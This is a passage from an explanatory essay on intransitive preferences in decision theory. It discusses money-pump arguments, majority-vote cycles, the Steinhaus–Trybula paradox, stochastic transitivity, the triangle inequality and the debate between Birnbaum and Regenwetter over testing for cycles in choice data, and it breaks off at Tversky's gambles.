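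Baccelli and Mongin find that this fails on closer inspection. Regret comes from comparing what a lottery paid with what the other would have paid on the same draw, and these comparisons are identical in the two cases. Disappointment, which comes from comparing what a lottery paid with what that same lottery might have paid, does explain the choices, but they say it violates the sure-thing principle. This seems a little harsh, because if disappointment is part of the outcome, 100 million from the risky lottery, which pays 139 million on average, is no longer the same outcome as 100 million for certain. The principle then has nothing to apply to, so it holds vacuously, as property α does in Sen's case.

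In Ellsberg's paradox, an urn holds one red ball and two that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone prefers betting on red to betting on black, but prefers betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", and no assignment of probabilities fits both preferences. Baccelli and Mongin separate uncertainty about what the urn contains from uncertainty about which ball is drawn. Existing theories that treat the two differently can then imply both preferences. This approach redescribes the uncertainty and leaves the prizes alone, so its relative success is little evidence about relabelling options. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020), Mongin and Baccelli had judged that redefinition fails for both paradoxes, but they were examining a different treatment by the philosopher Richard Bradley.

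Schwarz suspects that much of the disagreement is verbal. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they need a utility for goods that stays the same from one situation to the next. Philosophers want a general theory of how to pursue one's goals, whatever they are, and don't mind if any behaviour fits it. He also denies that sums of money are the default description of the options and that anyone who describes them differently is "redescribing" them. That is fair, but a researcher who collects pairwise choices to predict further ones, like the economists, can't use a theory that fits any behaviour.

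### Whether relabelling works in both directions

In *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference* (1993), the economist Paul Anand argues that rational preferences need not be transitive. Veit describes how Anand compares them to sport, where a team near the bottom of the table may have the right players to beat the top team, and nobody finds this illogical. Anand has also claimed that all intransitive behaviour can be redescribed as transitive, and all transitive behaviour as intransitive. If so, an observer who picks the description after seeing the choices can call them either transitive or intransitive.

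Menu labels establish the first half of the claim. The second half is true only if redescribing includes more than splitting options, because splitting never turns a record without cycles into one with a cycle. If splitting did create a cycle, every link in it would still be a choice the person really made after we erased the labels, so the original options would have formed a closed chain as well.

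Merging two options under one description can create a cycle. If a diner takes salmon over beef, beef over pasta and pasta over cod, there is no cycle. But if we call both salmon and cod "fish", the diner prefers fish to beef, beef to pasta and pasta to fish. An observer can also produce a cycle by assuming a preference that no choice revealed, such as that the diner prefers cod to salmon on Fridays, but that cycle comes from the assumption and not from the new description.

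The two halves of Anand's claim are therefore asymmetrical. Describing the options more finely can remove cycles but never add them. Describing them more coarsely can add cycles, and it removes one only if it merges every option in that cycle. If a record has no cycle among F, G and H, splitting those options further won't produce one. A cycle among them is weaker evidence, because the experimenter may have merged options that the chooser distinguishes, as with the two kinds of fish.

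As with the transcription rule, an experimenter can guard against arbitrary verdicts by deciding in advance which differences between options will count. If someone proposes a new distinction after a cycle appears, it should predict something besides the cycle it was invented to remove. For instance, the diner who distinguishes salmon from cod should also choose salmon when the menu offers both.

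## Whether a cycle can be held at a single moment

Time-indexing works only if the choices in a cycle happen one after another. If somebody could prefer F to G, G to H and H to F at the same moment, a change of mind could not explain the cycle. Philosophers have discussed this mainly while arguing about whether cyclic preferences are irrational, and their usual example is Mr S., the academic with three job offers.

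### The department head's bribes

Mr S. will give up $500 for a higher rank but not $1,000, so he prefers the full professorship ($5,000) to the associate one ($5,500), the associate one to the assistant one ($6,000), and the assistant one to the full one. Suppose his policy is to take the higher rank unless the lower post pays at least $750 more. This policy produces all three preferences, and he could write it down before anyone made him an offer. But he cannot put a fixed value on each step in rank. If every step were worth more than $500, two steps would be worth more than $1,000, and he would prefer the full professorship to the assistant one.

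Davidson and colleagues accept that Mr S. may have a good reason for each comparison, but deny that these reasons could justify the whole set. A rational choice, they say, is one where the chooser prefers no other available option, and Mr S. has no such choice among the three posts. They illustrate the problem with the original money pump, in which a department head who knows Mr S.'s preferences offers him the associate post instead of the assistant one for $25. Mr S. pays, then pays another $25 for the full professorship. The department head then offers him the assistant post, which he prefers to the full professorship. If Mr S. pays a third $25, he is back where he started and $75 poorer.

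Each bribe changes the difference in money between the two posts by only $25, so by his policy he still makes the same swaps in every round until he runs out of cash.

The pump assumes that Mr S.'s preferences stay fixed during the trades. If he had stopped caring about prestige just before the third trade, the department head would only have sold him what he wanted each time. A traveller who pays to change a ticket, and then pays to change it back when a meeting moves, has also spent money to end up where she began, but that doesn't make her preferences incoherent. Gustafsson (2022) makes the assumption explicit in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Some critics object that people must be free to revise their preferences. He replies that if you have to give up a cycle to avoid exploitation, the argument against the cycle has succeeded. This is a fair criticism of cyclic preferences, but the pump cannot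 show that anybody has them, because it assumes that Mr S. holds all three preferences throughout.

The argument also assumes that his preferences concern posts and not whole histories of trading. Perhaps Mr S. enjoys haggling and would rather lose $75 in an afternoon of it than spend the afternoon doing nothing, in which case he has bought something he wanted. Or he may regard a post he has paid for as worse when he could have kept it for nothing, and refuse to pay for that reason. Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that rationality requires this in the second case. His answer is close to Broome's limit on relabelling and raises the same question of who decides what a person may care about.

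Davidson and his co-authors answered another objection to transitivity by dating the options, so they need a reason not to date the posts offered to Mr S. If we date the posts, the assistant post before the trades and the assistant post after them are different alternatives, and Mr S. never gets back to his starting point.

### Paying without trading

If Mr S. knows all the offers in advance, he can protect himself by reasoning backwards. He foresees that once he is a full professor, he will pay to become an assistant professor again. Buying the full professorship would leave him an assistant professor with less money, which he likes less than being an associate professor. So he buys the associate post and stops there, having paid once for a post he did not already have.

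Gustafsson describes another scheme, the Upfront Money Pump, that works against people who think ahead. Suppose Mr S. is already a full professor, and the department head announces three offers:

1. Mr S. can pay $25 now, keep his post and close the matter.
2. If he refuses, he can become an associate professor.
3. If he refuses that as well, he can become an assistant professor. A third refusal leaves him a full professor at no cost.

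Mr S. knows he would accept the third offer, since he prefers the assistant post to the full one. Refusing the second offer would therefore make him an assistant professor, so he would accept it and become an associate professor. He must therefore choose between paying $25 to remain a full professor and becoming an associate professor. He pays, although refusing all three offers would have cost him nothing.

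The man makes only one choice here. He never acts on his other two preferences, but they affect that choice through his predictions of what he would do later. This suggests that a cycle can matter to a single decision, although an observer wouldn't see the cycle, only a man paying $25 to keep his job.

### One choice among three posts

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, sets out a shorter argument that Gustafsson proposed in 2013, which needs no trades or bribes. The department head offers Mr S. all three posts at once and makes him take one. Whichever he takes, he prefers another. If it is irrational to choose one option while preferring another, his preferences guarantee an irrational choice. Because this argument involves no trades, it avoids philosophers' earlier objections that Mr S. could see where the trades were leading and refuse more, or resolve beforehand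 not to make them.

Piper replies that a single choice cannot reveal a cycle:

1. The department head presents the posts neutrally, so nothing about them settles which one Mr S. prefers.
2. In this scenario, only his choice can settle it. The post he takes is therefore the one he most prefers.
3. If he ranks all three posts in one act, he may rank some of them equally, but the result is transitive.
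4. So he can prefer another post to the one he takes only if he made earlier, conflicting choices. A cycle then requires choices on more than one occasion, and so does a money pump.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Piper acknowledges that this step assumes the theory of revealed preference, on which choices fix preferences, and adds that Davidson and colleagues certainly did not reject that theory. But their paper recommends the dispositional view. Piper herself does not accept the theory of revealed preference. In a footnote, she suggests that the difficulty of imagining one act that reveals two inconsistent preferences is more than sufficient reason to reject it.

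Her reply therefore seems best read as the conditional claim that if choices fix preferences, nobody can have a cyclic preference at a single moment. She also challenges anyone who denies that choices fix preferences to explain how Mr S. could choose one post while most preferring another that he has never chosen.

### Dispositions that exist together

Dispositions provide the explanation. On Guala's definition, something has a disposition to behave in a certain way if its causal properties make it do so in certain circumstances. Salt in a dry jar is soluble even though it isn't dissolving. A thing can also have several dispositions that can't be triggered together. A wooden bowl may now be disposed both to crack if it falls on the kitchen floor and to float if it falls in the pond, even though it can't fall in both places at the same time.

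At noon on Tuesday, Mr S. may be disposed to choose the full professorship over the associate one, the associate one over the assistant one, and the assistant one over the full one. He can act on only one of these dispositions at a time, so an observer needs time to discover the cycle, even though Mr S. can have it at a single moment.

We can also easily describe someone who chooses one option but prefers another. *Irrationality and Indecision* (Sandmann, 2023) gives the example of Sophie, a hypothetical student who must choose a major. She prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She has only one decision to make, so nobody can use her as a money pump. Still, when she considers all three subjects together, she cannot justify any of them to herself. If she were indifferent, she could justify all three.

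Sandmann lists several ways out. Sophie might decide that she likes mathematics better than any of them, or settle for a less demanding justification. She might realise that a philosophy major could include classes on quantum theory. If nothing helps, he calls her solidly undecided. If she then signs up for physics at the deadline, it seems more accurate to say that she had to sign up for something than to call physics her favourite, as the revealed-preference view does.

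Sophie's case is not decisive, though. Sandmann describes her as going back and forth between the subjects, so Piper could say that she is passing quickly through a series of momentary rankings. A policy that someone writes down in advance, like Mr S.'s, is better evidence, because all three comparisons follow from the same sentence.

### From pairs to larger choices

Even if Mr S. holds the cycle all at once, his choice among three posts may not show that he is irrational. Levy points out that forcing him to take a post doesn't reveal what he prefers when all three are on offer, because his known preferences are only between pairs. Maurice, the traveller whose pairwise preferences among Rome, the mountains and home form a cycle, can happily choose Rome from all three, since going there makes him cultured and not cowardly. Levy thinks that people without Maurice's excuse can also choose among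 three options without deriving the choice from their pairwise preferences. They may still be irrational, but choosing among three options doesn't show that they are.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz also defines preference only for choices between two options. Preferring x to y means judging that x, and not y, would be worthy of choice if they were the only options. This doesn't automatically imply anything about a choice among x, y and z. He calls a cycle benign if some option is still worthy of choice from the whole set, and vicious if none is. Sophie's cycle is vicious for as long as she cannot justify choosing any subject.

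Rabinowicz also reports that the philosopher Howard Sobel distinguished two kinds of preference. A preference "tout court" reflects how welcome each option would be, given everything the person currently believes. Such preferences cannot form a cycle, because degrees of welcomeness can be ordered from lowest to highest. A pairwise preference reflects how welcome two options would be on the assumption that one of them will happen. That assumption can change what the person expects from each option, so pairwise preferences can form a cycle while the person's overall ranking stays the same.

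This is a problem for the argument from a single choice, which needs preferences that can form a cycle and also apply to larger sets. Mr S. can hold merely pairwise preferences in a cycle, but they do not settle whether he will regret his choice from three options. Preferences tout court would settle this, but they cannot form a cycle. Sophie may have the kind of preferences the argument needs, if she thinks that each comparison establishes which subject is better to study, whatever else the university teaches. But whether she thinks this is a further fact about her, which we can't infer from three pairwise choices.

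The Upfront Money Pump is less exposed to this objection, because Mr S. compares only two outcomes at each stage. Gustafsson also considers a rule that rejects an option only if another option is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. Under that rule, Mr S. may take any of the three posts, but he still pays the $25. Rabinowicz's earlier pump also works against people with foresight and benign cycles, but he doubts that being open to exploitation is enough to make preferences irrational.

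### The same cycle in a person and a committee

Guala supports his claim that very different mechanisms can produce a preference with two cycles of the same form. In the first, someone is choosing between cars X, Y and Z, which rank as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

Weighing comfort, speed and price against each other takes effort, so the buyer picks whichever car is better in more respects. The buyer picks X over Y for comfort and speed, Y over Z for comfort and price, and Z over X for speed and price.

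In the second case, a university committee is hiring. Its three members rank the candidates, from best to worst, Smith-Jones-Brown, Brown-Smith-Jones and Jones-Brown-Smith. The rules require a majority vote on each pair. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each time by two votes to one. Guala says that the buyer's cycle has a psychological cause and the committee's does not. Describing the cars differently might help the buyer, but the committee needs different rules.

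The committee is an especially clear case of a cycle without a change of mind. Suppose each member puts a ranking in a sealed envelope and a clerk works out the three votes. All three results are fixed once the last envelope is in, whatever order the clerk counts them in. The results form a cycle even though no member has changed a ranking or has a cyclic one.

It is less clear that the committee has a preference. One could say that it is just three people who disagree and a procedure that fails to settle their disagreement. Guala would answer that economists routinely apply choice theory to organisations, and that a preference need not be a mental state. The buyer's preference also comes from counting, so anyone who rejects the committee's because it comes from a majority count would also need to explain why the buyer's is genuine.

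More options can make the majorities in such a cycle almost unanimous. Rabinowicz describes a hundred options compared in a hundred respects, where each option loses to the next in ninety-nine respects and the last loses to the first by the same margin.

Cycles can also arise without majority counting. In an example by Schumm that Rabinowicz retells, a shopper compares boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. Suppose we score the shades as below, giving higher scores to those the shopper likes more, and the shopper cannot see a one-point difference.

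| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Box Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Box Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Between X and Y, the shopper notices only that Y has a nicer blue ball, and prefers Y. Between Y and Z, the shopper notices only that Z has a nicer green ball, and prefers Z. Between Z and X, the shopper notices only that X has a nicer red ball, and prefers X. Each time, the shopper takes a box that looks better in one respect and no worse in any other. Each choice is hard to criticise on its own, but together they form a cycle, even though the shopper's eyesight and tastes never change.

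### The gamble more likely to pay more

A single numerical rule can also produce a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, discuss three investments whose outcomes are independent of one another. In dollars instead of their millions, the gambles are:

- A pays 4 with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise.
- B pays 3 for certain.
- C pays 5 with probability 1/3 and 2 otherwise.

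The rule is to prefer whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. A beats B whenever A pays 4, which has a probability of 2/3. B beats C whenever C pays 2, which also has a probability of 2/3. C beats A whenever C pays 5, and also when C pays 2 and A pays 1, for a total probability of 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. Someone who follows this rule therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

This is called the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, after the two mathematicians who published it in 1959. If we lower the chances that A pays 4 and that C pays 2 from 2/3 to about 61.8%, each gamble beats the next about 61.8% of the time, so the lowest of the three winning probabilities rises from 5/9 to 61.8%. Steinhaus and Trybula proved that the three probabilities cannot all be higher than that if the gambles are independent.

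The original gambles all pay $3 on average, so somebody who cares only about the average is indifferent among them. If asked which gamble in each pair is more likely to pay more, that person can calculate the answers and should name A for one pair, B for another and C for the third. They can hold all three answers at the same moment, and they might not prefer any of the gambles. These comparisons express preferences only if the person also wants the gamble that is more likely to pay more.

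Some people have a good reason to hold cyclic preferences. In an example from Butler and Pogrebna, a fund manager gives a bonus to the broker who picks the portfolio that does best. A broker choosing between two portfolios should then pick the likelier winner, even though doing this for each pair leads to a cycle. A broker who relied on transitivity, and inferred from choosing A over B and B over C that A is better than C, would have a 4/9 chance of the bonus instead of 5/9.

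The cycle is benign in Rabinowicz's sense. Offered all three portfolios, the broker should take A, which pays the most with probability 4/9, against 3/9 for C and 2/9 for B. But if somebody then withdraws B, the broker should switch from A to C. This switch violates property α, as does the guest's choice of the second-largest slice of cake. It is sensible because A wins many of its bonuses when C pays 2, and with B gone, C wins the cases in which A pays only 1.

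However, the broker wants the bonus, and preferences about that are transitive. If we label each portfolio with its rival, A against B and B against C each offer a 2/3 chance of the bonus, C against A offers 5/9, A against C offers 4/9, and the remaining two each offer 1/3. These chances form a ranking with some ties. The broker has cyclic preferences over portfolios only as a means to getting the bonus.

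Without a bonus, the rule is harder to defend. Someone who will receive only the winnings from their own gamble has no obvious reason to care what the other would have paid. If they own A and follow the rule anyway, they will pay up to 99 cents to swap A for C, the same again to swap C for B, and the same again to get A back, because all the prizes that matter differ by at least a dollar. After three swaps at that price, they own A again but are $2.97 worse off than if they had kept it, whatever the draw, and their average gain is down to three cents.

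Butler and Pogrebna mention that the statistician John Pratt considered preferences for the probable winner unreasonable, and that others disagreed. They object that no theory that assumes transitivity is presented with the caveat that it cannot account for these preferences. Even if the preferences are unreasonable, people can still have them. Someone who reliably chooses the probable winner, and pays to do so, has all three dispositions at once and meets any ordinary test for preferring one gamble to another.

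Such a person still has no view of how good each gamble is on its own. Suppose one roll of a die settles both A and C, so that C pays 5 exactly when A pays 1. Each gamble has the same prizes and odds as before, but A now beats C two times in three, and the cycle disappears. Under this rule, the preference between two gambles depends on how their draws are connected, so a researcher who offers people such gambles, as Butler and Pogrebna did, has to tell them whether the draws are independent. The researcher could charge a small fee for each swap to find out whether people prefer the likelier winner or have merely identified it.

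## How majority counts create and hide cycles

When people choose differently on repeated trials of the same pair, researchers usually treat the option chosen more than half the time as the preferred one. This majority rule can make someone look intransitive even if their choices are transitive on every occasion. It can also hide the cycles of someone whose choices are never transitive.

### Choice probabilities

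The choice probability p(x,y) is the probability that a person takes x when the options are x and y. In a forced choice, p(x,y) and p(y,x) add up to 1. Researchers estimate these probabilities from repeated trials, so someone who takes F over G on 14 of 20 trials has an estimated p(F,G) of 0.7. (With language models, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, skip the repetition and calculate the probability directly from the model's output.)

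Two conditions extend transitivity to choice probabilities:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least 1/2, then p(x,z) is at least 1/2.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same condition, p(x,z) is at least as large as the larger of p(x,y) and p(y,z).

If somebody takes F over G 80% of the time and G over H 70% of the time, the weak condition requires them to take F over H at least half the time, and the strong condition at least 80% of the time. Leaving ties aside, the weak condition holds exactly when majority choices are transitive. The strong condition makes sense if people choose more reliably when the options differ more in utility, since the difference between F and H is the sum of the two smaller differences.

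People can easily violate the strong condition without anything resembling a cycle. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, describes someone who is indifferent between trips to Rome and Paris, and picks each half of the time. This person always takes Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, but still takes Rome plus a dollar over Paris only half of the time. The strong condition would require them to take it over Paris every time. This person also violates the weak condition, because of the exact ties. Rome ties with Paris and Paris ties with Rome plus a dollar, yet they never take Rome over Rome plus a dollar. But if they took Rome plus a dollar over Paris even 51% of the time, they would satisfy the weak condition, which Tversky tested in 1969, and still violate the strong one.

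### A majority cycle made of rankings

Suppose a chooser follows the ranking F-G-H on a third of occasions, G-H-F on another third, and H-F-G on the rest.

| Ranking | F or G? | G or H? | H or F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-G-H | F | G | F |
| G-H-F | G | G | H |
| H-F-G | F | H | H |
| Majority | F (2/3) | G (2/3) | H (2/3) |

The majority choices form a cycle and violate weak stochastic transitivity, because p(F,G) and p(G,H) are both 2/3 but p(F,H) is only 1/3. Yet the chooser has a transitive ranking on every occasion.

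This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The three members of the hiring committee that preferred Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown and Brown to Smith had rankings of this form. Here, one person's rankings on different occasions replace the three members' rankings.

The three rankings don't have to be equally common to produce a cycle. If the chooser uses no others, F loses to G only under G-H-F, G loses to H only under H-F-G, and H loses to F only under F-G-H. The majorities therefore form a cycle whenever the chooser uses each ranking less than half the time. If the chooser uses F-G-H 40% of the time, G-H-F 35% and H-F-G 25%, then F beats G 65% of the time, G beats H 75% and H beats F 60%.

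Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a case in which switching between rankings is sensible. A student, Jim, repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. He offers each pair 30 times, and she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. When Jim begins to doubt her rationality, she explains that she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and that she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays.

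If Jim had counted the choices separately for each weekday, he would have found three consistent rankings. An experimenter usually can't do this, because nobody records what determines the ranking, such as the participant's mood or what they notice first.

### The triangle inequality

A mixture of rankings can produce a majority cycle, but only within limits. To find them, we can score any single ranking of x, y and z by adding 1 point if x ranks above y, adding 1 point if y ranks above z, and subtracting 1 point if x ranks above z. If x is above y and y is above z, transitivity puts x above z, so the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If at most one of the first two holds, the total is at most 1.

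Every ranking therefore scores at most 1, and so does any weighted average of rankings. In a mixture, p(x,y) is the total share of the rankings that put x above y, so the average score is:

p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1

This is called the triangle inequality. In the example with three rankings, it gives 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly on the boundary, because each ranking scores 1.

Since p(F,H) equals 1 − p(H,F), we can write the inequality as p(F,G) + p(G,H) + p(H,F) ≤ 2. If someone takes F over G, G over H and H over F more than two-thirds of the time each, no mixture of rankings can explain those choices. (If the momentary utilities of the three options also varied independently of one another, the limit would be about 61.8% instead of two-thirds, as it is for the gambles in the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox.) Applying the inequality to the reverse cycle shows that the same sum must be at least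 1.

The inequality can also fail when the majorities are transitive. Another student, Bob, has an adviser who chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1. If the adviser always chose the nearest place, the first two preferences would hold together at least 80% of the time, so he would have to choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least that often. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that only the rationality of Bob's adviser could be questioned.

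### Cycles that cancel out

Suppose that a chooser prefers F to G, G to H and H to F in half of all rounds, and has the reverse cycle in the other half. A round is one choice from each of the three pairs. Over many rounds, each option wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so the chooser satisfies both weak and strong stochastic transitivity. The triangle inequality also holds easily, since 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2. On the scoring above, the first cycle scores 2, which no ranking could, but its reverse scores −1, so the average is 1/2.

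Very different choosers have the same choice probabilities of one half:

| How the chooser answers | Share of rounds that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| Follows F-G-H in half of the rounds and H-G-F in the others | None |
| Flips a coin for every choice | 1/4 |
| Follows a cycle in half of the rounds and its reverse in the others | All |

No test that uses only the counts can tell these three apart.

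Someone who follows only a cycle and its reverse will violate the triangle inequality only if they follow one of them in more than two-thirds of rounds. At exactly two-thirds, their choice probabilities match those of the chooser with three rankings. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) compares almost exactly these two cases. In one, 100 rounds are divided nearly equally among three rankings. In the other, 66 rounds follow one cycle and 34 follow its reverse. The choice proportions differ by at most one percentage point, although every round is transitive in the first case and none is in the second.

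Majority counts can suggest a clear ranking even when two-thirds of the rounds are cyclic. In an example from Birnbaum's 2021 paper, a third of the rounds follow the ranking F over G over H, a third follow the cycle F over G, G over H, H over F, and a third follow the reverse cycle. F then beats G, G beats H, and F beats H, each two-thirds of the time. These probabilities satisfy the triangle inequality and both forms of stochastic transitivity.

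### The case for testing mixtures

Regenwetter and colleagues think researchers should stop using weak stochastic transitivity to test individual preferences. As the case of Jim's adviser shows, it doesn't distinguish preferences that vary from preferences that are inconsistent. It also doesn't account for the size of the majority, so choosing F over G 51% of the time counts the same as choosing it 99% of the time.

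Another approach assumes that each person has one fixed preference and sometimes chooses against it by mistake. If somebody chooses F over G 55% of the time, this approach implies that the other 45% of those choices are mistakes. Regenwetter and colleagues find a theory that allows error rates near 50% unsatisfying, and prefer to treat the variation as real changes in preference. In their model, every choice follows some transitive ranking, but the ranking may differ from one choice to the next. They make no assumption about which rankings a person uses or how often.

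The technical companion paper *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) shows that the mixture model, though flexible, excludes more than weak stochastic transitivity does. With three options, every possible set of choice probabilities can be represented as a point in a cube. Weak stochastic transitivity allows three-quarters of the cube, and the mixture model's triangle inequalities allow two-thirds. With five options, weak stochastic transitivity allows about 12% of the possibilities and the mixture model 5%.

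For up to five options, a researcher needs to check only the triangle inequalities, because some mixture of rankings can produce any choice probabilities that satisfy them. Larger sets require further conditions, and the number of constraints grows very quickly, from 910 for six options to at least 488 million for eight.

Regenwetter and colleagues caution that a failed test would not prove that a person's preferences are intransitive. Forced choice gives people no way to report ties or missing preferences, so the model allows only strict rankings. Five options have 120 strict rankings but 154,303 transitive relations in total. Someone whose preferences are transitive but incomplete could choose in the same cycle every time out of habit, and so violate the triangle inequality by the largest possible amount.

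They also concede that a mixture containing cycles could fit the same data as a mixture of rankings, but they would keep the simplest model that fits until somebody finds a better one. On this basis, they conclude from a reanalysis of earlier experiments that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences. The appeal to simplicity is persuasive against the possibility that a chooser's two cycles balance exactly, but weaker against Birnbaum's examples, which don't need an exact balance.

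### What the counts leave out

Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that weak stochastic transitivity is a poor test and that the evidence for intransitive preferences is unimpressive. But he thinks they should have applied their criticism to the triangle inequality too. If the counts satisfy the inequality, some mixture of rankings could have produced them, but this doesn't show that one did.

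A violation also doesn't prove that anyone's preferences are intransitive. In 2021, Birnbaum described a person with one fixed ranking who slips on 10% of the choices between first and second place, 10% of those between second and third, and 30% of those between first and third. The resulting choice probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the same as for Bob's adviser. So the adviser may also have a fixed ranking but find one of the comparisons confusing. That comparison would be between the two options farthest apart in his ranking, which is a little odd but could happen if it involved the most awkward trade-off. Regenwetter and colleagues left open how to combine slips with mixtures, but noted that allowing for slips would only reduce the number of violations.

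Birnbaum also objects that their statistical test treats the choices as independent, as if the chooser drew a new ranking before each one. The experimenters put unrelated choices between the related ones to make this assumption more plausible, but Birnbaum doubts that such fillers can guarantee independence.

If the chooser with three equally common rankings keeps the same ranking for a whole round, no round contains a cycle. If the chooser draws a new ranking before every choice, the cycle F over G, G over H, H over F has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27, and its reverse has probability 1/27. A third of the rounds will then be cyclic, though the chooser never has a cyclic preference. Each pairwise choice has the same probability in both cases.

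If the choices are independent, the counts lose no information, because the probability of any pattern of answers is the product of the separate choice probabilities. Someone who switched at random between a cycle and its reverse before every choice would answer like someone flipping a coin, and no experiment on pairwise choices could tell the two apart. But it is doubtful whether such a person would have cyclic preferences in any useful sense, because each cycle would last for only one choice, and a single choice always fits some ranking. Birnbaum's objection therefore matters most when preferences last for several choices, as people's ordinarily do. It matters less for a language model that answers each question in a separate conversation, because those answers are independent by design.

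In *Reply* (2013), Cha, Choi, Regenwetter and colleagues point out that the triangle inequality does not assume independence, though the statistical test of it does. If a person's mixture of rankings drifts during an experiment, the choice probabilities still satisfy the inequality at every stage, so their average does too. Weak stochastic transitivity, however, can fail under averaging. The rankings F-G-H, G-H-F and H-F-G each satisfy it, but an equal mixture of them does not.

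This is a good answer to the worry that drifting preferences would make a transitive person look intransitive, but it doesn't address Birnbaum's main concern that an intransitive person can pass the test. The two sides also disagree about whether the choices in Regenwetter's experiment were independent.

### Keeping whole patterns

Birnbaum's alternative is to keep the answers from each round together. In the example where a cycle and its reverse cancel out, doing this would show that every round was cyclic.

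Real people also produce cycles by slipping, so counting cyclic rounds is not enough to show that their preferences are intransitive. The person who slips on 10%, 10% and 30% of choices in the three pairs will show one cycle in 24% of rounds and its reverse in less than 1%. Some researchers have taken this kind of imbalance as evidence of intransitive preferences, but here it comes entirely from slips.

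The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far a person's choices are from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine 102 options in a fixed order, with a single pair reversed. The reversal creates one cycle if the two options are two places apart, but a hundred if they are the first and the last.

Birnbaum separates slips from preferences by asking every question twice within a short block of trials. He assumes that a person's true preferences stay the same within a block, so if the two answers differ, one of them is a slip. If a person slips with probability e, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If they differ 18% of the time, for example, the slip rate is 10%. Birnbaum then uses these slip rates in what he calls a true-and-error model to estimate how often each of the eight possible patterns of answers to three pairs was the person's true preference.

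Asking about each pair twice helps because a cycle caused by slips usually disappears the second time. If the person in the last example shows the more common cycle once, the chance that they show it again in the same block is only 24%. Someone who truly had that cycle, and slipped on 10% of choices for each pair, would show it again 73% of the time.

In *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, Birnbaum (2013) constructs four sets of data, each with 100 blocks. In all four, the majorities form a cycle, with each option beating the next 60% of the time, and the counts satisfy the triangle inequality. The patterns are nevertheless very different:

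| Data set | Blocks with a cycle the first time | Blocks with the same cycle both times | What fits the patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | Several rankings, with slips |
| 2 | 73 | 53 | A cycle and its reverse, with slips |
| 3 | 41 | 27 | Both cycles and rankings, with slips |
| 4 | 28 | 5 | Independent choices |

Looking at whole patterns of choices does not resolve the fourth case. The chooser may be drawing a new ranking before every choice, or may have a single fixed cycle and make mistakes 40% of the time. Birnbaum noted in 2011 that these two explanations make identical predictions, and that which one seems simpler may be a matter of taste.

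### When preferences may change

Regenwetter and colleagues had considered using whole patterns of answers but decided it was impractical. Five options form ten pairs, which allow 1,024 patterns, so a researcher would have to estimate 1,023 proportions instead of ten. Most of the patterns would never appear in an experiment of realistic size. Birnbaum recommends running larger experiments and, where data are scarce, combining some of the patterns before testing.

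Cha and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which concerns what they call the blocking assumption. Birnbaum lets preferences change between blocks of trials but not within them, so the researcher decides when preferences can change, and participants aren't told. In Regenwetter's experiment, some pairs came up for the second time before others had appeared once, so the trials had no natural division into blocks. If preferences can change at any time, a mixture of rankings and a mixture of cycles can both fit any record of choices perfectly, without assuming any response errors.

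Birnbaum replies that an experimenter can separate the blocks with other tasks, or put them on different days, and that the data can still contradict the model. For example, the model predicts that people who change their answer within a block will switch from F to G as often as from G to F. Finding 25 blocks with the first kind of switch and only 5 with the second would be evidence against the model. This doesn't fully test the assumption, though, because if people changed their minds within blocks equally often in both directions, the model would count the changes as slips.

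Even so, changes of mind within blocks are not a very plausible explanation of repeated cycles. Suppose every block in the second data set asked about F and G, then G and H, then H and F, and then repeated the three questions in the same order. No ranking fits more than two cyclic answers in a row, so a person who always had a ranking and always answered according to it would need at least two changes of mind to give the same cycle twice. The 53 blocks with a repeated cycle would therefore require at least 106 changes of mind, each at the right moment to reproduce the earlier answers.

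## What experiments on people show

In 1969, Tversky designed gambles that he expected would lead some people to choose in a cycle, and several of his participants did. Researchers have argued ever since about whether those people had intransitive preferences, switched between rankings or made mistakes. In later experiments that separate these explanations better, most people choose transitively most of the time, but a minority choose in cycles that are hard to explain as mistakes or switches between rankings.

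### Tversky's gambles

Tversky used five gambles, each with a single prize:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

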